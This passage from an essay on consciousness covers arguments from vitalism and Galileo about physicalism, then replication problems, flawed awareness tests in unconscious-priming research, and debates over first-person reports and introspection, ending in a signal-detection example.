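Chemists were slow to abandon the claim about organic chemicals. Vitalism survived Friedrich Wöhler's artificial synthesis of urea in 1828, although textbooks often say that this experiment ended it. The leading chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius answered that urea could not be a fully organic compound. Others worried that Wöhler had obtained one of the ingredients, cyanate, from an animal's horn, so life might still have been necessary. Hermann Kolbe dealt with that worry in 1845 by making acetic acid from purely inorganic materials. Decades after Wöhler's experiment, Louis Pasteur was still arguing that fermentation requires living organisms, which also turned out to be wrong.

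The dispute about embryos also depended on experiments. Wilhelm Roux killed one of the two cells of a dividing frog egg, and the other grew into half an embryo. Roux inferred that development is mechanical, with each cell carrying the material for its own part of the body. In 1891 Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo instead of killing one, and each grew into a whole animal. Driesch concluded that physics and chemistry only partly determine how an embryo develops and that a vital factor determines the rest.

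LaPorte argues that in every case where vitalists lost, people could see from the start what kind of discovery would refute them. To refute the claim that only living things could produce organic chemicals, someone had to make one without using living things, but didn't need to understand how the reaction worked. To refute Driesch, biologists had to find mechanisms that regulate development. These disputes were about which mechanisms exist, and nobody asked how a mechanism that performed every function involved in regulating an embryo could amount to regulating it.

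LaPorte uses digestion to explain what is missing in the case of pain. Digestion breaks food down into substances the body can absorb and use. Suppose we know the chemical laws by which a stomach's contents turn into such substances. We can't then coherently say that the laws hold and the conditions are right but no digestion occurs. If we found a stomach like that, we would have to conclude that we had the chemistry wrong. Now suppose that pain has always been found with the firing of certain nerve fibres, called C-fibres in the traditional example, until doctors find an injured soldier in whom the same firing goes with the taste of beer. We would have to revise our list of which firings go with which experiences, but our account of how neurons fire could stay the same. Philosophers call this missing connection between neural firing and experience the explanatory gap, a name from a 1983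 article by Joseph Levine.

The fourth claim in the table is the most damaging to the analogy. Vitalists cited consciousness as one of their main reasons for thinking that life involved something immaterial, and L. R. Wheeler still did so in 1939. If biologists had answered that argument, Searle would not need an analogy, because they would already have explained consciousness. They left it unanswered, but the word "vitalism" came to mean only the claims that had failed, which made it easy to suppose that all of vitalism had been refuted.

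LaPorte seems to be right that the defeat of vitalism gives little reason to expect an explanation of experience, but it may still be a reason to be cautious about predictions that no explanation is possible. The vitalist Driesch thought that no mechanistic account of development would be enough, and mistook the limits of the mechanisms then imaginable for the limits of all mechanisms. A philosopher today who can't conceive of any physical explanation of pain might be making the same mistake. LaPorte allows that the history of emergentism might supply a better precedent than vitalism but doesn't know of one.

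### Goff and Galileo

Goff (2019), in *A Post-Galilean Paradigm*, offers an explanation of why physical science has done so well with everything except experience. Before Galileo, people thought that the physical world was full of qualities, with redness on the surface of the tomato and spiciness in the paprika. Galileo wanted to describe the physical world in mathematics, but an equation can't capture how red looks or how paprika tastes. So he moved these qualities from the physical world to the soul of the perceiver, which he regarded as outside science. That left size, shape, location and motion, which physicists have since described mathematically with great success.

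Goff thinks that people who expect the past success of physical science to extend to consciousness have forgotten how that success came about. Galileo set aside the sort of qualities that make up an experience. Similarly, if a town council counted only its adult residents, even a century of perfect annual counts would not show how many children lived there.

Some of the best-known successes in physics seem to support Goff. Physicists explained heat as the motion of particles and colour in terms of wavelengths of light. Their account of heat explains why a kettle boils and why metal expands, but not the feeling of warmth, which they treated as an effect on the person who touches the kettle. An opponent of Melnyk can say that such cases moved the problem into the mind, where it remains unsolved.

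A physicalist can reply that a method's original purpose doesn't settle what it can do. Galileo offered the telescope to the rulers of Venice as a way to spot distant ships, then used it to find moons around Jupiter. So even if he designed physics to leave out qualities, later scientists may have found a way to bring them in. This is fair, but it answers only part of the argument. Galileo needed some reason to think the telescope worked on planets as well as ships, and he could test it on things whose appearance was already known. Physicalists would need a comparable reason to think physical explanation works on qualities.

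Another reply is that something can be missing from the vocabulary of physics and still have a physical explanation, as kidneys do. Carroll (2021), in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, takes a view of this kind. For Carroll, "having conscious experiences" is a useful category for describing how people live and behave. It corresponds to events at a more basic level, but the description of that level doesn't include the notion of consciousness. On this view, consciousness is missing from fundamental physics for the same reason that kidneys are. Goff would accept this reasoning about kidneys, which are defined by what they do, but not about the taste of paprika. Their disagreement about what experience is therefore comes before any disagreement about the history of physics.

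If Goff is right about Galileo, the success of physics is not evidence that experience is physical. This doesn't show that experience is not physical, so Goff needs a further argument for a positive view, which he takes from the work of Bertrand Russell and Arthur Eddington in the 1920s. Physicists describe how an electron behaves, for example how its mass resists acceleration and its charge repels other electrons, but not what it is in itself. Similarly, someone can know how the king moves in chess without knowing whether the piece is wood or plastic. Goff proposes that matter, in itself, consists of forms of consciousness, which is a kind of panpsychism. He describes the proposal as simple, elegant and fully consistent with what scientists know about the brain. This consistency gives panpsychism no experimental support that other views lack, and Goff accepts that anyone who tries to explain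 the correlations neuroscientists find, including materialists, has started doing philosophy.

### Zanotti's objection

Melnyk goes directly from what is true of other phenomena to what is probably true of mental ones. Other physicalists go by way of a prediction about science. Zanotti (2022), in *Consciousness, Neuroscience, and Physicalism*, examines this second route, which runs as follows:

1. Materialistic science has succeeded in the past.
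2. So scientists will eventually give a materialistic account of consciousness.
3. So physicalism is true.

Critics usually object that the argument begs the question by assuming that consciousness is the same sort of thing as the rest of nature. Zanotti concedes that physicalists can avoid this charge, but says the argument still fails because of a structural problem called transmission failure.

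An argument transmits justification if a person's reasons for believing the premises become reasons for believing the conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether every valid argument does this. *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the standard example, a proof by G. E. Moore: I have a hand, therefore there is at least one material thing. The conclusion follows, but some philosophers say the premise gives it no support. My reason for believing that I have a hand is that I seem to see one. On their view, that is a good reason only if I am already entitled to think there is a material world, so the proof would not help someone who doubted that.

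The induction about consciousness can be seen as having the same structure. Scientists can give a correct materialistic account of consciousness only if consciousness is physical, so anyone who doubts that it is physical has just as much reason to doubt that scientists will ever give one. Science's past successes won't remove that doubt, because the doubter thinks they concerned a different sort of thing. The record therefore supports the prediction that such an account will come only for someone who already has grounds for thinking that consciousness is physical. That person can't then use the prediction as a new ground for physicalism, because they needed physicalism to reach it. This fault differs from begging the question, because physicalism need not be one of the argument's premises.

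The seriousness of the problem depends partly on an unsettled dispute about Moore. Some philosophers think that seeming to see a hand is a good reason to believe in it, as long as one has no particular reason for doubt. A physicalist could likewise say that science's long run of success is a good reason to expect more, unless there is a particular reason to think consciousness is different. But LaPorte's explanatory gap and Goff's account of Galileo are meant to be such reasons, and the physicalist would have to answer them first. Melnyk's version has no step about future science, so the objection doesn't apply to it in this form, but it still needs a reason to think that the mental cases are like the others.

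### An illustration with numbers

People are rarely certain whether consciousness belongs with the things that scientists have already explained. For someone who is undecided, we can work out how much a record of scientific success should affect their confidence that consciousness is physical. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose scientists have investigated 98 kinds of phenomena and all 98 have proved to be physical. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for predicting the next case in a series. After s successes in n cases, the probability of success in the next is (s + 1) / (n + 2), which here is 99/100, or 0.99. The rule assumes that the cases are alike in the relevant way and that every rate of success was equally likely at the outset.

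That figure applies only if consciousness belongs with the 98. Let r be the probability that it does, and suppose that if it doesn't, the chance that it is physical is 0.1. The person's overall confidence should then be:

confidence = r × 0.99 + (1 − r) × 0.1

With r at 0.5, this comes to 0.495 + 0.05, or 0.545. If scientists investigate another 100 phenomena and these also prove to be physical, Laplace's figure rises from 0.99 to 0.995, and the person's confidence rises by a quarter of a percentage point. No number of further successes could raise it above 0.55 while r stays the same. Changing r has a much larger effect.

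| Record | r | Confidence that consciousness is physical |
|---|---|---|
| 98 out of 98 | 0.5 | 0.545 |
| 198 out of 198 | 0.5 | 0.5475 |
| 98 out of 98 | 0.9 | 0.901 |
| 98 out of 98 | 0.1 | 0.189 |

So the length of the record hardly matters once it is reasonably long. That makes it less of a problem that there is no obvious way to count phenomena. Melnyk mentions dozens of kinds of rock and thousands of species, and one could count each separately or count geology and biology as one success each.

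Melnyk could object that the calculation treats r as fixed. The past successes include the heavens, chemistry and life, each of which seemed to many people to be an exception to ordinary physics, so they are better evidence about other things than successes with rocks alone would be. Arguably, the relevant series is much shorter and contains only these apparent exceptions. Three successes in three cases give 4/5, or 0.8, by Laplace's rule. If a person is 90 per cent sure that this is the right series for consciousness, and keeps the figure of 0.1 otherwise, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73, so three cases that are probably relevant can raise the probability more than 98 cases of doubtful relevance.

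This is probably the best use a physicalist can make of the history, but the choice of cases is open to challenge. Free agency also seemed to be an exception, and LaPorte lists it with consciousness among the vitalists' claims that biologists left unanswered, so a list of settled cases leaves out some that may be harder. The three successes also concerned what things are made of or what they do. Someone who thinks experience is more than that will put r low for the short series as well. A convincing account of pain as a job the brain does, along the lines of Melnyk's sketch, would give that person a reason to raise r, but discoveries about more kinds of rock would not.

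## How often findings replicate in the sciences closest to consciousness

Most experiments on consciousness are recent and use the methods of psychology and neuroscience. The record of those two fields is therefore a closer guide than the record of chemistry or geology, where researchers have had a long time to discard their mistakes. One way to assess the record of psychology and neuroscience is to ask how often findings replicate, meaning that researchers who test the same claim on new data get the same result.

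A finding can replicate without being valid, that is, without meaning what researchers take it to mean. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy can show the same wrong weight every morning. Similarly, psychologists might repeatedly find that a briefly flashed word speeds up people's responses, but be mistaken in thinking that nobody saw the word. Still, it makes sense to check replication first, because there is little point in arguing about what a result means if it was a fluke.

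### The SCORE replications

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a programme called SCORE to find out whether people and machines can predict which published claims will replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), a study within that programme, tested 274 claims of positive results from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of psychology, economics, business, education, political science and sociology. The replication teams used the original materials where they could and sent their plans to reviewers before starting. If the original researchers had measured an effect correctly, the typical replication had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting it, a probability known as statistical power.

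Researchers most often count a replication as successful if the effect goes in the same direction as the original and is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. By that standard, 151 of the 274 claims (55.1 per cent) replicated. If each paper counts once, however many claims it contributed, the figure is 49.3 per cent. For another 40 per cent of papers, the new study found no significant effect, and for nearly 10 per cent it found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

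The effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other, so that share fell from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent. Some of the fall would have happened even if every original claim had been true. Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results, and a result is more likely to reach significance when luck has exaggerated it. The replications were not selected for being positive, so they did not have this bias.

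How many claims replicated depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got figures from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent of papers. The lowest figure comes from requiring the original effect to lie within the margin of error of the new one, so a replication can fail because its effect is too large. The highest comes from pooling the old and new data and testing whether the combined effect is significant, so the original data count again in the test of the original claim. The median of the 13 figures was 49.3 per cent, the same as the figure by the common standard.

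Researchers can also disagree about what the same data show. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), another SCORE team gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts. The analysts reached the original conclusion in 74 per cent of their analyses, but found nearly the same effect size in only 34 per cent.

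These figures are an indirect guide to research on consciousness, since none of the six disciplines was neuroscience. The replication rate of 49.0 per cent in psychology rests on 58 papers, so the margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points either way. The replication teams could repeat only the studies they could afford, and a brain-imaging study costs far more to repeat than a questionnaire. Tyner and colleagues say one could argue equally well that expensive research replicates more often, less often or about as often as cheap research.

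Perception researchers often test each person hundreds of times and compare that person's responses under different conditions, which removes much of the noise from differences between people. But stimuli that people don't see tend to have small effects, so studies can easily miss them or report them when they don't exist. The SCORE results are a good reason to wait for a replication before believing a surprising finding about consciousness. They are not a good estimate of the chance that any particular finding is true, especially since a true claim can fail to replicate and a false one can replicate.

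### Unconscious reading and arithmetic

Researchers often study what consciousness is for by testing what people can do without it. In a typical experiment, they flash a word or number (the prime) for a few hundredths of a second and cover it with a pattern (the mask) so that people say they saw nothing. Then they show something clearly visible and measure whether the prime changed the response to it, an effect called priming.

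In 2011 Liad Mudrik and others reported that people could combine an unseen object with the scene around it. In 2012 Asael Sklar and others reported that people could read sentences and do arithmetic unconsciously. Later studies with more statistical power, including one by Mudrik, did not replicate the first finding, and several researchers challenged the second.

In 2012, François Ric and Dominique Muller reported that people could follow an instruction to add two numbers without consciously seeing either the instruction or the numbers. Tal and Mudrik tried to replicate this in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules* (2024).

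In their version, each trial began with the word "add" or "feel", shown for 30 milliseconds with masks before and after it. Two digits, such as 2 and 3, followed for 20 milliseconds. After a mask lasting 1.2 seconds, a visible letter or digit appeared, and the participant pressed a key to say whether it was a number. If people had added the hidden digits, they should have recognised the sum, 5, as a number faster than they recognised other digits. If they had also followed the hidden instruction, this should have happened only after "add". Ric and Muller had found this pattern in French, with 14 trials in each condition. Tal and Mudrik also found it when they reanalysed the original data, and the probability of an effect that large arising by chance was 0.021.

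Tal and Mudrik registered their plan and had it approved by reviewers before collecting any data. They chose a sample of 126 people, which gave them a 95 per cent chance of detecting the effect they expected, and tripled the number of trials to 336. In their first experiment, they adjusted the contrast for each person so that the primes were as strong as possible without being visible. After each trial, participants rated on a four-point scale how much of the primes they had seen. After the main session, participants took two tests in which they chose which word or pair of digits had just appeared.

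Tal and Mudrik tested 269 people to get 126 usable participants. They excluded 74 who did better than chance on one of the tests, 87 who had too few usable trials, and some others. The remaining participants were right 50.3 per cent of the time about the words and 50.0 per cent about the digits, so they were plainly guessing. They also showed no priming. The data were about seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Tal and Mudrik added some of the exclusion criteria after they began collecting data, but the result was the same when they excluded only the people who did better than chance.

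Rating the primes after every trial may have distracted people from the task, so in their second experiment Tal and Mudrik followed the original design more closely, with no ratings during the main session and no adjustment of contrast. They tested 154 people and kept 126, leaving out those who reported that they had noticed the hidden stimuli or worked out the purpose of the experiment. This time the primes were not fully hidden. Even on trials where people said they had seen nothing, they identified the word correctly 58.1 per cent of the time and the digits 52.6 per cent. The participants still showed no priming, and the data were six or seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Tal and Mudrik also found no priming when they combined the two samples, a total of 252 people.

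This is strong evidence that the original effect was either a false positive or much smaller than it looked. It is weaker evidence about unconscious processing in general. To show the effect, a person would have had to understand the instruction, remember it, apply it to the digits, add them and hold the answer for over a second, and we can't tell from the experiments which step failed. The original finding was also a problem for global neuronal workspace theory, which predicts that unseen stimuli can't direct behaviour this flexibly, and that problem has now mostly gone. But other theories don't necessarily predict unconscious addition either, so its absence is only weak evidence against them.

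### Selecting participants after the fact

Apart from bad luck, false claims about unconscious processing are easy to make for a statistical reason. Researchers usually give participants an awareness test with two possible answers, so someone who sees nothing should get about 50 per cent right. Researchers commonly drop participants who do better and analyse only those who scored at chance, but this relies on a short, noisy test to identify who is unaware.

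Suppose that everyone in a study can see enough of the prime to answer correctly 60 per cent of the time, and that the test has 40 trials. On average a person will get 24 right, but some will be unlucky. The probability of getting 20 or fewer right, which is a score of 50 per cent or less, is:

P(X ≤ 20) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 20, ≈ 0.13

Out of 200 such people, about 26 would therefore count as unaware. They see the prime as well as the other 174 and will show as much priming on average. A researcher who analyses these 26 will find priming in a group that seems to have seen nothing. A test with 160 trials would misclassify fewer than 1 per cent of the 200.

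The problem remains even if some people really are unaware. If 100 people see the prime as before and another 100 see nothing, about 13 of the first group and 56 of the second will score 50 per cent or less, so nearly a fifth of the supposedly unaware group can see the prime. If those who see it respond 20 milliseconds faster after a matching prime and the others show no effect, the supposedly unaware group will still be almost 4 milliseconds faster on average.

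Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, explains this as a case of regression to the mean. People with very low scores on one measure tend to be closer to average on another, because part of what made their first score low was bad luck, which doesn't carry over. If both scores are in standard deviations from the average, the expected score on the second measure is:

expected priming score = r × awareness score

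Here r is the correlation between the two measures, which was 0.28 in Shanks's simulation of 200 participants. The quarter with the lowest awareness scores averaged 1.31 standard deviations below the mean on awareness but only 0.34 below it on priming, close to what the formula predicts. The average priming effect was 101 milliseconds in the whole group and still 64 milliseconds among those who scored at or below zero on awareness.

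Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin disputed Shanks's conclusion in 2021, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* is a reply to them. How much selection distorts a result depends on how noisy the awareness test is and how strongly awareness and priming are correlated, so the argument does not show that every effect found in a selected group is false. Researchers have proposed several ways to correct for the distortion. Tal and Mudrik excluded people in this way in their first experiment, but the argument does not undermine their result, because the error tends to create apparent priming and they found none.

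### Awareness tests with too little power

A related mistake is to test a whole group for awareness, find no significant result, and conclude that nobody was aware. A test with too few people or trials can easily miss awareness. Unlike in most of psychology, this low statistical power makes it easier for researchers to get the result they want, because they hope to find no awareness.

Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, examined this problem in studies of contextual cuing. In these experiments people look for a T among many Ls, and some arrangements of the letters repeat. People gradually become faster at finding the T in repeated arrangements than in new ones. Most don't seem to recognise the repeated arrangements afterwards, so psychologists had long treated the learning as unconscious.

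Vadillo and colleagues collected 181 analyses of awareness tests from 73 studies. The result was not significant in 78.5 per cent of them, but if nobody had been aware, that figure should have been about 95 per cent. Across the 96 results for which they could calculate an effect size, people recognised the arrangements better than chance, by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. When they left out every significant result, the average was still 0.16.

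Vadillo and colleagues found that awareness tests with more trials were more likely to detect awareness. In one earlier experiment, a test that detected no awareness with 24 trials detected it with 96. If journals had preferred to publish significant results, small, imprecise studies should have produced most of them, which is the opposite of this pattern.

Researchers find the learning in the vast majority of these experiments, so contextual cuing replicates well, but the claim that it is unconscious is in doubt. Vadillo and colleagues conclude that the learning was conscious, which goes a little further than their figures support. A small average level of recognition could come from a minority of people, and it doesn't show that recognising the arrangements made people faster.

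*Increasing power for detecting awareness* (Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests that make better use of the data. Researchers usually estimate from their sample how much scores vary between people. The first test instead uses the variation that probability theory predicts if everyone is guessing between two answers. With 20 people and 100 trials each, the standard deviation of the group average is 0.5 / √2,000, or about 1.1 percentage points, so an average above 51.8 per cent would be significant evidence of awareness. The second test is for cases where some people score well above chance and others well below, since these scores can cancel out in an average. When the researchers reanalysed 79 published effects from 15 papers, the new tests sometimes detected awareness that the usual ones had missed.

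*How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming* (2024) reports an experiment on priming by the meaning of words, in which selecting participants afterwards and using weak tests could wrongly support a claim of unconscious priming. The researchers say that many past experiments, including their own, fall short of the standards they now recommend.

### The 2025 recommendations

A group of 32 researchers with different views about consciousness tried to agree on better methods. They met three times, and kept only recommendations that at least two-thirds of them supported. Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, in *Studying unconscious processing* (2025), set out the ten that passed, which are roughly as follows:

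1. Use both an objective measure of awareness, in which answers are right or wrong, and a subjective one, in which people describe what they experienced.
2. For the objective measure, ask people to choose between two answers about the feature that is supposed to have the effect.
3. For the subjective measure, prefer the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four steps from no experience to a clear one.
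4. Take both measures on every trial if possible.
5. Include some trials with no stimulus.
6. Use enough trials to measure both awareness and the effect precisely.
7. Don't count a trial as unaware if the person reported a brief glimpse.
8. Check whether the result could be due to people or trials wrongly classified as unaware.
9. Say exactly what "unconscious processing" means in the study.
10. Justify the choice of measures, and say how the conclusions would change if they were flawed.

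The sixth recommendation from Stockart and colleagues addresses a common imbalance: researchers in 12 studies used an average of 335 trials to measure the effect but only 82 to measure awareness. The third recommendation was more controversial, with 78 per cent support, partly because people differ in how strong an impression they need before they say they saw something. Stockart and colleagues also advise researchers to register their plans in advance and to test directly for the absence of awareness. The tenth recommendation is even more important because a study's methods can predict which theory of consciousness its results will support.

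The group left nine issues open. One of the field's deeper disagreements is about people who say they saw nothing but do better than chance when they have to guess. Some researchers think they saw something faintly and were reluctant to say so. Others take the correct guesses as a sign of unconscious processing. Stockart and colleagues say there is currently no definitive way to decide between the two interpretations. Better statistics can establish that the guesses are above chance, but not which interpretation is right.

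### Findings that have held up

Some effects are dependable. People take longer to name the ink colour of a word when the word spells a different colour, and psychologists have found this so often that they use it as a classroom demonstration. Some evidence for unconscious processing doesn't require anyone to be completely unaware of the stimulus. In some masking experiments, lengthening the delay between the prime and the mask makes the priming stronger but the prime harder to see. If priming depended only on how well people saw the prime, it should have got weaker.

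Researchers who use this method don't have to prove that awareness was zero or exclude people who saw something. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer recommend this kind of approach instead of selecting trials or participants afterwards. Critics reply that a single process could in principle produce both trends, and the method often requires many participants. So far it has worked mainly with simple stimuli. It supports the claim that a shape people barely see can speed up or slow down a simple response. This is much weaker than the claim that people can read a sentence or add two numbers without being aware of them.

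## First-person reports as scientific data

In the experiments on priming, researchers relied partly on what people said they had seen. Nearly all research on consciousness depends at some point on what people say about their own experience, but there is an argument that experience can't be scientific evidence:

1. Scientific evidence must be public, so that different investigators can check it.
2. A person's experience is private, because nobody else can observe it.
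3. So a person's experience can't be scientific evidence.

Rejecting first-person reports as evidence would rule out more than research on consciousness. An optician who asks which of two lenses looks sharper relies on the patient's experience, and so does a doctor who asks whether a painkiller is working. Philosophers who want to keep such evidence disagree about where the argument against it goes wrong.

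### Replies to the argument

Goldman (1997), in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, rejects the first premise, that scientific methods must be public. Cognitive scientists regularly use what people learn by introspection, or attending to their own minds, though no investigator can introspect someone else's. This practice conflicts with the rule, and Goldman gives up the rule. He also rejects a weaker rule that would allow a private method only if someone had shown publicly that it was reliable.

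Goldman later argued that attempts to validate introspection independently are circular. To check whether people are right when they say they saw nothing, a researcher needs some other sign that they saw nothing, but has to trust some reports to know what that sign means. Goldman suspects that scientists believe their participants because they trust their own introspection, and he doesn't think this is unreasonable.

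Piccinini (2010), in *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*, thinks that allowing private methods would let pseudoscience into science. Some people claim to see coloured auras around others. Their method is to place a person against a white background, concentrate on the middle of the person's forehead for at least 30 seconds, and wait for a halo to appear at the edge of their vision. Most people who try this see no halo. If private methods were acceptable, believers could say that only gifted people can see auras, and the study of auras would count as science.

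Piccinini therefore keeps the first premise but denies that it rules out reports. On his definition, a method is public if different investigators can use it to answer the same questions and get the same data. They don't have to repeat every observation. An astronomer who alone saw a flash in the sky still used a public method, because other trained observers would have seen it if they had been looking. Asking people about their experience can meet this standard, since two psychologists can put the same questions to the same person and record the same answers. Piccinini calls this approach self-measurement in *How to Improve on Heterophenomenology* (2010). The person is like a pressure gauge on a boiler, which anyone can read even though only the gauge is connected to the steam.

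Piccinini's main example is a method developed by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random during the day, and they write down what they were experiencing just before each beep. The next day, an interviewer questions them about it in detail. One participant, Fran, reported up to ten mental images at once, some lasting for hours or days, and didn't seem to experience anything as a figure against a background. Hurlburt correctly predicted that she would not see ambiguous drawings switch between two interpretations, such as a vase and two faces, although most people do. She also used to watch three televisions at once, and could count money while taking part in one conversation and listening to others.

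Piccinini regards all this as public evidence that Fran's reports were accurate. The drawings are weaker evidence than he suggests, because only Fran could say whether she saw them switch. Hurlburt was therefore checking some of her reports against another. Other people could observe how she handled the televisions and the money, but someone might manage several tasks at once without having ten images in mind.

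Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who wrote a book about the method together, both think the dispute over publicity distracts from the more important question of when to trust people's reports. Schwitzgebel points out that neither side forbids any study that the other allows. Piccinini agrees that this question is central but thinks a researcher's view of publicity affects how carefully the researcher answers it. An investigator can do little except notice contradictions if only the participant can check a report. If a report is like an instrument reading, the investigator should ask further questions, look for other evidence, and have two people classify the answers without knowing the hypothesis.

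Dennett proposed a method called heterophenomenology, the study of another person's experience from the outside. He describes it as a conservative extension of objective science that covers everything about human consciousness (Dennett, 2003). Researchers record what people sincerely say about their experience, along with their behaviour and brain activity, but do not assume that what they say is true. Suppose a woman says that she can picture her childhood home in as much detail as a photograph. The datum is that she says so, and researchers then have to explain why. She may have a detailed image, or she may have a sketchy one and fill in any detail as soon as she wonders about it.

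Piccinini objects to staying neutral about whether reports are true. Once engineers have good reason to think a gauge works, they use it to find the pressure rather than merely record where the needle points.

Chalmers goes further and counts experiences themselves as data. In *How can we construct a science of consciousness?* (2004), the data on someone listening to music include both what the music is like to hear and what the listener says about it. Only the listener has direct access to the experience. Other people learn about it from the listener's report, much as a chemist accepts a colleague's account of a measurement. They have to assume that other people are conscious and that their reports mostly reflect their experience. Chalmers accepts that nobody can test this assumption directly, but compares it to physicists' assumption that there is an external world and that perception tells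 them about it.

Dennett and Chalmers could run the same experiments and still disagree about when the work was finished, because Chalmers would want an explanation of the experience as well as the report. Collecting more reports won't settle their disagreement, since both accept the same reports.

Piccinini seems to be right that the original argument confuses two kinds of privacy. An experience is private because only one person has it, while a method is private if other investigators can't use it and get the same data. The argument shows that experience is private in the first way, but the rule about science concerns the second. *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology* adds that experimenters also depend on their own experiences when they observe other people, just as they have to see a dial to read it. Still, a public method can give wrong answers, because investigators may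 agree about what a person said when the person was mistaken.

### How accurate introspection is

Schwitzgebel argued in 2008 that people are often wrong about their own current experience, even in favourable conditions. One of his examples is peripheral vision. Many people think they see a wide area clearly, with only the edges blurred. They can test this by taking a playing card without looking at it, staring straight ahead, and slowly bringing the card in from one side at arm's length. Most people are surprised at how close to the centre it has to come before they can tell its suit and value.

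The card directly shows only what a person can identify. It bears on experience because people who try it tend to take back what they said about how clear everything looked. Either they were wrong before or they are wrong now, unless their experience changed when they began to attend to it, a possibility Chalmers also raises. *Could Introspection Be Unreliable* points out that some critics of introspection call its claims untestable, while psychologists say they have shown many of them to be false, and both can't be right about the same claims. If the card is evidence of a mistake, outsiders can sometimes check what people say about their experience.

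Some mistakes in first-person reports are only mistakes in communication. McKilliam's *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* gives the example of someone who saw a flash but pressed the wrong button. Such slips are equally likely in either direction, so researchers can average them out over many trials. Differences in how people use words are harder to remove because they recur on every trial. For the same experience, one person may report a "brief glimpse" and another "no experience".

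At other times people may be wrong about the experience itself, especially when they can't examine it closely. For example, someone completely absorbed in playing the piano has to stop being absorbed to examine what the absorption is like.

Privacy makes mistakes in first-person reports harder to find, though it doesn't make the reports unscientific. If two people disagree about whether a pool is colder than 20 degrees, they can both feel the water. But some people say that imagining their house is a little like seeing it, while others say they have no visual experience when they imagine something. One group may be mistaken, or the two groups may have different experiences, and neither can observe the other's to find out.

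These difficulties don't justify rejecting introspection altogether, because its reliability, like that of experimental science, varies with the question. The philosophers Tim Bayne and Maja Spener made this reply to the sceptics in 2010, and *Calibrating Introspection* calls the wholesale rejection of introspection "not credible". Even Schwitzgebel accepts that some features of visual experience are too obvious to get wrong easily. Chalmers notes that people can usually tell what colour they are experiencing in the centre of their vision. They have far more trouble with finer details, and nineteenth-century introspective psychology collapsed when rival schools couldn't agree about what they observed.

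*Developing Dark Pessimism Towards the Justificatory Role of Introspective Reports* (2019) treats reports as measurements and concludes that problems with the method prevent them from strongly supporting claims about consciousness. Gamez (2014), in *The measurement of consciousness*, also treats them as measurements but proposes that researchers state their assumptions openly. Two examples are that what people report during an experiment varies with what they experience, and that people have no experiences they couldn't report. Researchers can then present their results as true given these assumptions. This makes the reasoning clearer, but someone who rejects an assumption has no reason to accept the results that depend on it.

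### Objective and subjective measures

Most experimenters ask simpler questions than Hurlburt does. They might ask whether a shape was visible, which is a subjective measure, and whether it was a square or a diamond, which is an objective one.

Psychologists have known for more than a century that people's reports of what they perceive can disagree with their performance on perceptual tasks. In the 1880s, Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested themselves by feeling a light pressure on a finger, followed by a slightly stronger or weaker one. They judged which was stronger and rated their preference for that answer over the other from 0 to 3. According to Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, they were right well over half the time even when their rating was 0. In 1898 Boris Sidis described an experiment in which people looked at cards with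 letters and digits from so far away that they reported seeing only a faint blur. They still did better than chance at guessing whether a card had a letter or a digit, and which one. Sidis took this as evidence of a second self that perceives what the waking self can't.

A less dramatic explanation is that the people saw the character faintly but were unwilling to call that seeing. Or they may have seen something they weren't asked about. Someone who makes out a blur with a flat top can choose 7 over 0 without having seen a digit. When the researcher asks about awareness only later, people may also have forgotten what they saw.

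Neither kind of measure is obviously the right one. Objective measures track experience perfectly only if people experience everything they can discriminate, which assumes that there is no unconscious perception. For subjective measures to do so, people must report a visual experience exactly when they have one. Jimenez and colleagues point out that people can report an experience only if they have access to it, and some researchers think that objective measures are closer to phenomenal consciousness. We therefore can't assume that subjective measures track phenomenal consciousness and objective ones track access.

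### The criterion problem

In 1960 the psychologist Charles Eriksen objected that subjective measures might show only how cautious people are about saying they saw something. Signal detection theory makes this objection precise. According to the theory, a stimulus produces an internal signal whose strength varies from trial to trial, and random activity produces some signal even without a stimulus.

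In the simplest version, the signals on blank trials follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The signals on stimulus trials follow a bell curve of the same width but with a higher mean. The distance between the two means is the person's sensitivity, written d′. The person says "yes, I saw something" whenever the signal is above a certain level, which is the criterion. If k is the criterion and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

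share of stimuli reported = Φ(d′ − k)

share of blanks reported = Φ(−k)

Suppose two observers both have a d′ of 1, but one has a criterion of 0.5 and the other 1.5. If half the trials are blank, they will perform as follows.

| | Bolder observer | More cautious observer |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Stimuli reported | 69% | 31% |
| Blanks reported | 31% | 7% |
| Correct yes-or-no answers | 69% | 62% |
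| Correct forced choices | 76% | 76% |

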